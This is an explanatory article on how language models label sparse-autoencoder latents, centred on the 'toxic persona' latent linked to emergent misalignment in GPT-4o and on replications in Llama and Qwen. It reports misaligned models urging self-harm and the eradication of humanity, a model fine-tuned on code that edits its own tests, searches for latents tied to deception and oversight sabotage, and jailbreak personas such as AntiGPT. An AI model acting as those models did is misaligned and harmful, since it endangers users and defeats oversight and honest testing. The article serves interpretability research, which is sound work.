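# Automated labels for sparse-autoencoder latents and their evaluative tone

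## Sparse autoencoders, feature labels and emergent misalignment

An automated label is a short description that one language model writes of a component inside another. Researchers use these labels to interpret sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of separate parts. Most labels are mundane, such as "legal terms and court case references", but some bear on safety. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used the name "toxic persona" for a part of the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly affects whether the model misbehaves. A name like this combines a description with a judgment, and the usual labelling procedure has no step that separates them.

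### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called an activation, and the next layer computes new vectors from these. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each vector has 512 entries.

Single entries, or neurons, are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their preferred explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more patterns than it has neurons by storing each pattern as a direction across many neurons. This works because only a few of the patterns appear in any one passage.

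An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer vector f from it, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep the k largest entries of f and set the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE of this type, with 16 million entries in f, on GPT-4 activations.

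Each entry of f is a latent, also called a "feature" in many papers. A latent's activation is its value in f, one number per token, and the latent is active on tokens where that number is above zero. A latent's direction is its column in W_dec, a vector of the same length as x. The second equation therefore adds b_dec to a sum of the latents' directions, each weighted by its latent's activation. If three latents are active on a token, with activations 4, 1.5 and 0.2, x̂ is b_dec plus 4 times the first latent's direction, 1.5 times the second's and 0.2 times the third's.

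A latent's activation depends on the text the model has processed so far, while its direction determines what it contributes to later layers. A label written from texts on which the latent is active describes only what activates it.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The latents don't capture the remaining variance, so no label describes it.

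### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents without names. Someone has to work out what the texts that activate each latent have in common, and there are far too many latents for people to do this by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 latents, of which researchers tend to inspect about a hundred by hand. Wang and colleagues worked with 2.1 million latents. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, although roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

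Machine labelling is cheap by comparison. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The basic loop runs as follows:

- Researchers run the model and its SAE over a large body of text, record the latent's activation on every token, and keep the passages on which it is highest. This is the latent's top-activating text.

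- They show those passages to a language model, the explainer, usually with the active tokens marked, and ask for a sentence that captures what the passages share. That sentence is the label.

- They give the label and a fresh set of passages to a scorer, which may be the same language model or another one. The scorer uses the label to predict where the latent is active, and the match between prediction and fact becomes the label's score.

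The loop goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons before anyone had large SAEs to label. GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8 out of a possible 1, and conceded that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

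Later the same year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to SAE latents. On average these scored better than neurons, though the advantage had nearly disappeared by the model's final layer. The paper also lists the labels of the first five latents in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, which gives a fair idea of what the method produces. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and the legal label quoted earlier scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it was worse than useless as a guide to where the latent is active. It reads as smoothly as the others, so fluent wording is no evidence that a label is right.

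Versions of the loop vary a good deal. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists explainers from several companies and source texts ranging from general web pages to Yelp reviews and bills before Congress. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the excerpts that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed their explainer were only 32 tokens long, a line or two of text. They acknowledged that such short excerpts make complex latents harder to identify.

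*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the explainer up to ten top-activating excerpts per latent, plus five from each quarter of its activation range so that weak activations counted too. The test used excerpts from separate articles: up to 50 on which the latent was active, 50 random ones on which it was inactive, and up to 50 deliberately confusable ones, called hard negatives, on which it was inactive but a latent with a similar direction was active. Two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, each wrote labels and tested the other's.

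Using two models guards against biases peculiar to one of them, but not against biases they share. Kim and colleagues point out that the labels have no answer key, that language models both write and grade them, and that people check very few. Templeton and colleagues claimed less for their own machine-written labels, comparing them to a helpful "variable name". The comparison fits because a programmer who sees a variable called `total_price` can make a good guess about its contents, but still has to read the code to find out what the program does with it.

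### Steering and the logit lens

Two other techniques start from a latent's direction, and so bear on what the latent does to the model's output.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations and observing what the model then writes. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the addition applies to every token at the layer on which they trained the SAE:

x′ = x + α d

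where d is the latent's direction and α the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever the latent promotes and a negative α pushes it away. Too strong a push produces gibberish, so they limited the strength for each latent to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

Templeton and colleagues used a similar method, fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This result supports the label because the researchers had chosen it from texts about the bridge, then tested it in conversations where the latent would normally be inactive.

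The logit lens takes less compute because it needs no generated text. A language model's last step is to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, by comparing the final activation vector with each token's vector. The logit lens applies the same comparison to a latent's direction, skipping any layers in between, and lists the handful of tokens that score highest. A researcher then has to interpret the list.

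The text that activates a latent and the latent's effect on the model's output can support different labels, both of them correct. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active mostly on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the model, support for "s" as the next token fell the most. "Apostrophes" is therefore a good label for where this latent is active, and "the s after an apostrophe" is a good label for its effect.

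### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

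Researchers have since produced the effect with wrong medical, legal and financial advice, with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and even with data whose individual samples are harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect strictly. Both the question and the bad content of the answer must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. Under this definition, a model trained to give bad medical advice does not show the effect just by giving more of it.

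Wang and colleagues define the misalignment they measure as "showing malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoting illegal or unethical actions". Intent also seems to matter in the training data. When researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, fine-tuning on it mostly did not produce the broad misbehaviour.

Emergent misalignment does not seem to require harsh training data. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, with models trained on technical advice that was subtly wrong. The subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment. Part of that gap may come from the grading, since models trained on the cartoonish advice gave more absurd answers, which the graders counted as incoherent.

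Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character, or persona, that the model already contained. Others point to the intentions implied by the data, or to properties of the training process. The label "toxic persona" is therefore not neutral, because "persona" is a term from the first explanation.

### Four things a label may name

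A label can refer to at least four properties of a text. Its subject matter is what it is about. Its evaluative tone, or valence, is how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant it sounds. Harmful intent is an aim to cause harm. The last property is the kind of speaker, meaning the sort of person who seems to be talking, such as a customs officer or a film villain. In ordinary writing these tend to travel together, because insults often come from hostile people and concern ugly subjects. They are still different properties, as a short invented news report shows:

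> At Tuesday's meeting the depot manager told staff that women "haven't the brains for engine work". It was a disgraceful thing to say, and the mechanics who walked out were right to go.

The subject is sexism at work. There are two speakers, an indignant reporter and the bigoted manager the reporter quotes. Both are harsh in tone, since the manager shows contempt for women and the reporter shows contempt for the manager. The report has no harmful intent, because the reporter sides with the mechanics. The manager may have some, but one quoted remark is not enough to tell.

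Suppose a latent is active on this passage and on others like it. "Sexist and derogatory remarks" would be a natural label whichever of the four properties the latent tracked. Texts with only some of these properties would help distinguish between them. An encyclopedia entry on discrimination in garages keeps the subject but not the harshness, while a furious review of the depot's coffee is harsh about a different subject. A polite memo asking the office to lose women's applications on purpose has harmful intent but no rude language. A passage in which the manager chats about football keeps only the speaker.

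Real latents divide in a similar way. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on discussions of gender imbalance in professions, such as the observation that most nurses are women. They also found latents for hatred and slurs. "Prejudice" could loosely label either kind, but steering with them had very different effects. With the gender latent switched on, Claude completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and commented on the history of the profession. With a hatred latent set to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and expressing disgust at itself for writing it.

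The same model also has separate latents for two kinds of praise. One is active on flattery, which is meant to please, and the other on sarcastic compliments, which use similarly positive words without that aim, such as "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!"

One latent is active on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. An explainer working from those texts would almost certainly give it a grim label. Yet Templeton and colleagues estimated that this latent contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" when Claude refused to tell a user how to make methamphetamine. They warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

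The usual terms for faulty labels do not capture these differences either. Kim and colleagues sort faulty labels by what the explainer overlooked, and they put topic, domain and tone in one category.

The word "toxic" can describe a subject, a tone of voice, conduct meant to hurt or a type of person. If researchers call a latent "toxic", readers can't tell from the label alone which of these four properties they have found.

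## How the "toxic persona" latent and its relatives got their names

Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million latents and named ten of them. Software did most of the narrowing, but people set the selection criteria and chose the final names. Arditi and Chen describe a similar search on two smaller models in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They printed the explainer's labels in full and gave some latents short names of their own, so readers can tell the explainer's wording from theirs.

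### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, which has had no training as an assistant, because they expected the representations behind emergent misalignment to form during pre-training. They used about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text and kept 64 latents active on each token. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code.

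To find out which latents the fine-tuning had changed, they took 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues that might draw out misbehaviour. Ten of these concern health. Seven give the model an opening for unethical advice, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly, and five are about power, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all the tokens of these conversations, leaving out the system message, and calculated

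Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before fine-tuning

The researchers averaged each latent's change in activation (Δ) over nine fine-tuned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different fields and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. A latent's number is its rank by this average, so the toxic persona latent, #10, had the tenth-largest increase. None of the nine latents ranked above it made the final list, so a large increase in activation doesn't guarantee that a latent has much control over misbehaviour.

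Prompts that invite misbehaviour could tilt the ranking towards latents with unpleasant content. Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts, which gives some idea of how much this matters. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Among the others in the final ten, one fell to 795th and two dropped out of the top 1,000. So the four strongest latents don't seem to depend on the choice of prompts, but the researchers might have missed some of the rest with different prompts.

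Wang and colleagues then used steering to narrow the list. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o's activations at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer, and kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect under this limit. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made those models behave better.

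The cap on incoherent answers gives each latent its own maximum strength, so a latent's score reflects how much misalignment it can produce before too many answers become incoherent. A latent that reaches the cap at a low strength can therefore score lower than other latents, even if it produces more misalignment than they do at that strength.

### What counted as misaligned

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the steered answers from 1 to 5 on "how evil the model is" and counted a 4 or 5 as misaligned. Signs of evil included a clear intent to hurt people, encouragement of crime, openly racist or sexist statements, and a desire for power that would lead to harm. Answers that were merely weird or extreme did not count. If the grader classed an answer as a refusal or as off-topic, garbled or obviously satirical, the researchers sampled a new one.

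The grader's instructions ruled out the satire category for harmful answers, even when the model seemed to be joking. A steered model that recommends robbing a bank can therefore score as evil even if the recommendation reads as a dry joke. This matters for the names because latents connected with sarcasm could pass this filter without making the model hostile in any ordinary sense.

A different test would probably have led to different names. Wang and colleagues also ran a preliminary search on a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on cheating code, such as code that edits the tests it is supposed to pass. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so they switched to prompts that check for bluffing about tools, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. The search found a "deception" latent, which is highly active on conversations where one character lies to another, and a "description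 of crimes" latent, but neither name appears among the ten.

In later work, OpenAI researchers instead selected latents by comparing answers from a single model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to each answer (its attribution) and selected the ten latents with the largest difference in attribution between misaligned and aligned answers. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, a latent cannot rank highly just because fine-tuning made it more active everywhere.

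### The ten names

To name the ten latents, Wang and colleagues collected the texts that most activated each one from two public datasets, WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (real conversations with chatbots). OpenAI's o3 model wrote explanations of these texts, and the researchers also read the texts. They also used the logit lens to find the tokens that each latent's direction most promotes. The published list gives a short name and a description for each latent but does not show which words came from o3.

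The table lists the latents' names in order of steering effect. Each percentage is the share of GPT-4o's answers that the grader counted as misaligned when the researchers steered with that latent.

| Latent | Short name | Misaligned answers | Description | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | 57% | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, executions, freeing |
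| #89 | sarcastic advice | 43% | bad-advice satire encouraging unethical or reckless schemes | align, mission, cycles |
| #31 | sarcasm/satire | 38% | sarcasm and satire tone in reported speech | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | 23% | sarcastic fan-fiction action and comedic Q&A banter | magically, idiot, scheme |
| #340 | "what not to do" | 15% | sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | misuse, dishonest, quickest |
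| #274 | conflict in fiction | 9% | fan-fiction snippets of diverse pop-culture franchises | punish, creepy, dear |
| #401 | misc. fiction/narration | 8% | mixed-genre textual corpus | liberated, rehabilitation, rescued |
| #249 | understatement | 7% | downplayed significance in fictional narratives | casually, harmless, accident |
| #269 | scathing review | 6% | snarky negative entertainment and experience reviews | miserable, pathetic, terrible |
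| #573 | first person narrative | 6% | English first-person reflective prose and dialogue | relish, joy, paradox |

Wang and colleagues connect six of the ten latents with sarcasm. It is the main theme in the names or descriptions of three (#89, #31 and #55), and is more loosely linked to the other three, which concern "what not to do", understatement and scathing reviews. Another three latents concern fiction or narration. The remaining one is the toxic persona latent, the only one of the ten whose short name condemns a kind of person.

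It also has by far the largest effect, at 57%. This is close to the scores of the models fine-tuned on bad advice, which ranged from 56% to 71%. The last five latents are all below 10%.

Wang and colleagues call the group "misaligned persona" latents. The name fits the effects of steering with these latents better than it fits the texts that activate them. For example, the description "mixed-genre textual corpus" mentions neither a persona nor misalignment.

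### The evidence for "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues support their reading of latent #10 with evidence from web text, chat text, jailbreak prompts, steered answers and promoted tokens.

On web text, the latent is most active on offensive speech by morally questionable characters. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reproduces three such passages under the captions "Nazi war criminal", "Fiction villain" and "Misogynist". In the first, two German airmen laugh about firing on a crowd at a market. The "villain" is a fairly mild one, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction who plots to trick Harry into marrying her. The "misogynist" boasts of a foolproof system for seducing women. Another of the latent's top texts is an article about the Ernie awards, which mock sexist comments.

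Three of these four texts also contain disapproval of the speaker. The article about the airmen warns that their conversations make "disturbing, often harrowing reading", the man who hears about the seduction system cringes, and the Ernie awards exist to ridicule the remarks they quote. The texts are consistent with a latent for bad characters, but also with one for offensive quotations or one for passages that attack somebody's conduct.

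Wang and colleagues note that the latents' strongest activations often don't fall on the tokens most "diagnostic" of misalignment. They suggest that many of the ten latents track properties shared across long stretches of a document, and they found no obvious link between the specific tokens that activate these latents and the concepts in their names. A person or an explainer must therefore infer what a latent represents from the whole passage, which has many properties the latent could be tracking.

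Some of the chat texts are jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its rules, along with the answers they produced. The rest are passages that a user has pasted in and flagged as offensive or controversial. In those, the model processes the user's judgment of the passage along with the passage itself.

The jailbreak evidence is the best support for the word "persona". Some jailbreaks ask the model to become a character with no rules, while others present a harmful request as historical research or as part of a story. Wang and colleagues had o3-mini sort prompts from a collection of real jailbreaks by whether they describe an "atypical and transgressive" persona. Latent #10 was most active on the persona jailbreaks, less active on the others and barely active on ordinary instructions. If it responded only to harmful requests, the two kinds of jailbreak should have produced more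 similar activations. But the comparison shows little about how the latent responds to harmless personas, such as a pirate, because it had no separate group for them.

When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the latent, its answers sounded like a comically evil character. This supports both "toxic" and "persona" in the name, though it shows the latent's effect on answers, not which texts activate it. OpenAI cautions that answers steered strongly enough to be misaligned are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

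The tokens the latent promotes are the weakest support for "persona". Wang and colleagues summarise them as related to killing, attacks and executions. Four of the seven tokens they list fit that summary, and the other three are "car", "allot" and "freeing". The list suggests violence more than insults and has little to do with any particular character.

They conclude from this evidence that the latent represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. The evidence for some sort of character is reasonably good, because it comes from both the texts that activate the latent and the answers the model gives when steered with it. The word "toxic" is less exact. They summarize the latent as corresponding to expressions that are "morally questionable, toxic, or intentionally harmful", which are three different things. For example, a sexist joke may not be meant to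 hurt anyone, and a calm plan to poison a reservoir is intentionally harmful but contains no abusive language.

In the announcement, OpenAI also calls this latent the "misaligned persona" latent, although the paper uses that term for the whole group. A reader who saw only the two names could easily take them for two latents, since "toxic" describes the character and "misaligned" describes how an AI model behaves. Wang and colleagues kept "toxic persona" in the abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

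### A helpful persona from the other end of the ranking

The same method can find latents that become less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Wang and colleagues added an appendix about these latents in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gave more detail that December, using GPT-5 as the explainer. Steering with the latent that decreased most, #−1, restored good behaviour in all the misaligned models.

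Latent #−1 shows how the idea of a persona can enter a latent's name at a late stage. GPT-5 described the web texts that activate it most as "instructional explanatory content". The post describes these texts as reminiscent of ChatGPT's usual tone, and calls this a subjective impression. Of all the latents, #−1 is the most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. It also ranks ninth among latents that are more active when the model answers as an assistant than when it answers as a user. Based on this evidence, OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" latent.

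In the August list, this latent's short name is already "assistant persona". The December list has the same description but uses the short name "explanatory content", and gives the new name only after the extra evidence. Either short name is defensible, but the December order shows that people added the persona and had reasons beyond the explainer's reading of the texts.

Another latent in this group, #−66 "sad news", is active on obituaries and other expressions of grief, and it promotes tokens such as "tragic" and "devastating". Steering with it makes misaligned models behave better. Steering with latent #573, which promotes "joy", makes GPT-4o behave slightly worse. Neither latent was part of a test of tone, and each is a single case, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating gloomy content as a sign of misalignment.

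### The search in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen worked with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, during a research fellowship at Anthropic in May 2025. When they learned of OpenAI's similar work, they stopped and published what they had as a partial replication.

Their SAEs had 131,072 latents each. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained the SAEs on the chat models. About 70% of the training text was pre-training data and 30% was chat, plus a small amount of insecure code and bad medical advice. When they compared mixtures, they found considerably fewer latents relevant to misalignment in SAEs trained only on pre-training text, although they were not very confident in this result.

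They made the models misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Then they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the medical questions from that dataset and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer begins. The selection used two formulas:

δ = average activation in the fine-tuned model − average activation in the original model

s = cos(δ, d)

Here δ is the vector for the overall change in the model, d is a latent's direction, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Arditi and Chen kept the 200 latents with the highest s. This method ranks latents by how closely their directions match the overall change, whereas Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning. The highest similarity among the latents Arditi and Chen went on to present was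 0.141, so none of those latents comes close to accounting for the whole change by itself.

They measured each latent's effect by steering the models on 32 multiple-choice questions, each with one good and one bad option, and recording the change in the probability of the bad option. One question is about what to do with a lost wallet containing $500. As they point out, a latent that makes the models favour the letter A could score well on this measure even if it is unrelated to morals. Based on the results, they concentrated on layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen.

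To label the latents, they ran each original model on 500,000 chat samples and 500,000 samples of pre-training text. For each latent, they showed Claude Sonnet 4 the eight passages from each source on which the latent was most active and asked it to describe the latent. They also asked Claude to rate the latent's relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10.

In the last step, Arditi and Chen manually reviewed the top 200 latents, using Claude's descriptions, its ratings and the steering effects, and picked ten per model that they found particularly interesting. This is a sensible way to find leads, but a latent with a grim description probably had a better chance of being picked than one with an equal effect and a dull description. The twenty published labels are therefore a poor guide to how often such latents have grim labels.

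The selection was fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. All ten Llama latents stayed in the top 200 every time, while nine of the ten Qwen latents appeared in at least two runs and five in all three. But the chosen latents also grew stronger in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by less. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses such latents and that any fine-tuning partly undoes the suppression. If so, some of the increase is unrelated to bad advice. Removing the ten latents did reduce misaligned answers, which suggests that at least some of them contribute to the behaviour.

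Claude's labels are longer and more qualified than the names in the OpenAI list. Four of the ten Llama labels mention jailbreaks or other attempts to extract harmful content from an AI, which is unsurprising given that half of the passages came from chat logs. The first two Qwen labels are about sarcasm, like several of the GPT-4o names. Other labels, such as those for mischievous characters, climate change denial and code injection attacks, have little obvious connection with bad advice.

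Arditi and Chen gave short names to the eight latents they discussed individually, and these names drop most of the qualifications. Claude described one Llama latent as covering abusive relationships, "ranging from educational discussions about abuse patterns to explicit depictions of harm", and Arditi and Chen called it a "psychological manipulation" feature. The short name does not show that some of the texts explain abuse to people who may want to recognise it.

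In other cases Arditi and Chen added information that Claude's label lacked. Claude labeled one Llama latent as detecting "toxic, discriminatory, or offensive speech". They noticed that it is active just before a discriminatory quotation, for instance on the opening quotation mark, and named it "about to output discriminatory content". They suspected that their method picked out this kind of latent because it measured the change at the token just before the model's answer. They also found an "opposite" latent, which is active on antonyms as well as on jailbreaks.

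Two of the harshest short names go beyond Claude's wording. Claude described one Llama latent in terms of jailbreaks and instructions to "act unethically" or engage with evil themes. Arditi and Chen called it an "evil persona" feature after seeing that its top texts contain requests for the model to play an evil character and that steering with it made Llama express eagerness to cause destruction. They chose "cruelty / sadism" for a Qwen latent active on violence and torture. Claude's label covers the violence but not enjoyment of it, and "sadism" came from a steered answer in which Qwen described the pleasure of making people suffer.

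## Where evaluative wording can enter a label

A harsh word such as "sadism" can enter at the last step of labeling, when people choose a short name for the latent. Words of praise or blame can also enter earlier, when researchers choose latents, collect texts and write the explainer's instructions. Several studies measure how these choices affect labels in general, but no published study seems to measure how they affect a label's evaluative tone.

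Bias here means that a label is harsher or kinder than the texts across the latent's whole range of activation. A harsh label isn't necessarily biased, since any accurate label for a latent that is active only on torture scenes will sound grim.

### Choosing the latents

People who study misalignment rarely label a random sample of latents. Templeton and colleagues, for example, searched for latents related to unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and dangerous information. They concluded that many latents seem "plausibly" useful for safety, but that they had not shown any to be useful in practice.

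A search like this makes the published list of labels sound grim even if the explainer has no bias. Labels of randomly chosen latents would show how much of the grimness comes from the search. Arditi and Chen had a suitable comparison group, 100 latents sampled at random, but they used it to compare changes in activation rather than labels.

The problem is worse when researchers select latents by their existing labels. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes such a filter. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is prompted as an "AI safety research expert" to decide whether a latent is related to safety, for example because it concerns violence, stereotypes or refusals. The only evidence about the latent in the prompt is its label from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their labels. The filter can therefore admit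 a latent with an unduly harsh label and exclude a relevant one with a bland label, and any bias in the original labels carries over into the next study.

The choice of texts also limits which latents can get a label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 latents from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M and ran the model on 10,000 short passages from each of several sources. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, 258 of the latents were active at least once, compared with only 215 on Wikipedia. They didn't report what the inactive latents had in common, but a latent for personal insults would presumably be harder to find in an encyclopedia than in a comment thread.

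### Choosing the texts

The concern that a label depends on the text collection, or corpus, is older than SAE labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. A researcher could therefore write a confident label that covers only part of what the neuron encodes.

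Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to common text corpora, which cover only narrow parts of possible English. They found the same effect for weighted sums of several neurons' activations. This result is relevant to SAEs because their encoders also compute weighted sums of activations.

Van der Ben and colleagues show that the corpus matters for SAE latents too. They labelled and scored the same latents with the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code and C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the scores changed with the corpus. Depending on the model and the type of score, only 2% to 41% of the variation came from stable differences between latents, and the researchers consider anything under 50% poor. Some of this instability is legitimate, since a latent for legal language may have little to respond to in code. But the scores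 were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

The labels themselves changed less. Van der Ben and colleagues used a small language model to turn each label into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between labels of the same latent. The average across corpora was 0.84 for Pythia and 0.82 for Apertus-8B, a larger Swiss model. Paraphrases of a single label scored about 0.95. Without a figure for unrelated latents, it is hard to judge how similar labels scoring 0.84 are. The measure could also miss a change of tone, because "political argument" and "inflammatory political argument" share most of their meaning.

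For latents linked to misalignment, the main choice of example text is between web text and chat logs. Wang and colleagues looked at both for their three main sarcasm latents. In web text, latent #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastic advice, #31 on sarcastic speech reported in the third person, and #55 on sarcastic quotations from fictional characters. In chat logs, all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. The web passages suggest labels about kinds of writing, while the chat passages suggest a personality, and "sarcastic persona" became the umbrella term for all three.

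Chat logs could introduce words of blame in a similar way. They contain many attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, so the strongest examples in these logs for a latent for role-play, opposites or step-by-step instructions may be jailbreaks. An explainer given these examples could reasonably write about "bypassing safety guidelines", even if the latent activates just as strongly on text from a drama class.

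A corpus can also lack the texts that would correct a label. *FADE* (2025), a study of why some latents get poor labels, gives the example of a latent for line breaks. Preparation had removed the line breaks from the text used for labelling, so the explainer could not find the pattern. Something similar could happen to a latent for poisons if the corpus has many murder mysteries and no toxicology. Wang and colleagues used different web text for labelling and for training the SAE, so the mix of topics may also have differed. Neither study tested whether such gaps make labels harsher.

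### Showing only the strongest activations

Many explainers receive only the passages on which a latent is most active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, ranks stored passages by their highest activation, keeps up to 12 and cuts each to at most 18 tokens on either side of the peak. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI's method instead samples from ten bands that cover a latent's activations from weakest to strongest, and N2G uses up to 16 passages chosen at random from all those on which the latent is active.

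When a latent activates more strongly on more intense language, basing its label only on the strongest examples could distort the label's tone. For example, a latent for disagreement might activate weakly on "I'm not sure that's right", moderately on a heated committee meeting and strongly on two neighbours screaming at each other. An explainer shown only passages of the last kind would probably write "hostile arguments". A latent for approval could be labelled "gushing praise" for the same reason.

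Paulo and colleagues have compared ways of choosing the passages. According to van der Ben and colleagues' summary of the results, the passages that activate a latent most strongly lead to concise, specific labels that don't capture its whole range. Random passages lead to labels that cover more varied contexts, and passages from every activation band can lead to labels that are too broad. Overly broad labels would complicate a study of tone. If "hostile arguments" became "conversations between people", the label would sound milder mainly because it was vaguer.

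Van der Ben and colleagues also tested how much the choice of strong passages affects the labels. They drew ten passages at random from each latent's top 100 and repeated this five times. The labels stayed fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 or 0.89, so the wording probably doesn't depend much on which of the top 100 are picked. The experiment doesn't show whether the top 100 resemble the thousands of weaker examples below them.

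### Writing the instructions

An explainer's instructions can be almost free of evaluative language, with no hint that the researchers are looking for bad behaviour. For example, Van der Ben and colleagues asked for the "concept, pattern, or behavior" that a latent detects and told the explainer to say when the pattern was unclear. Their sample descriptions were about mathematical equations and Python code.

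Arditi and Chen's request for a misalignment rating was less neutral. If it was in the same prompt as the request for a description, it could have skewed Claude's description toward whatever in the passages might justify a high rating. The rating was useful for sorting 200 latents, but requesting it separately, after Claude had finished the description, would have removed this possible influence.

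Research on labeling prompts has mostly concerned accuracy. *FADE* compares ways of marking the active tokens and varies the number of passages and worked examples. More passages led to better labels, at a higher cost. There doesn't seem to be a comparison of SAE labels produced by a neutral prompt and by one that mentions safety, though it would be no harder to run.

### Latent 33274

One of Arditi and Chen's Llama latents, number 33274, shows how these choices can combine. In its label, Claude first describes contexts with "opposite" or "anti" framing, then emphasizes "particularly strong activation" on jailbreaks that use oppositional personas to get around safety guidelines. Claude's example is AntiGPT, which tells a chatbot to act as the opposite of its normal self.

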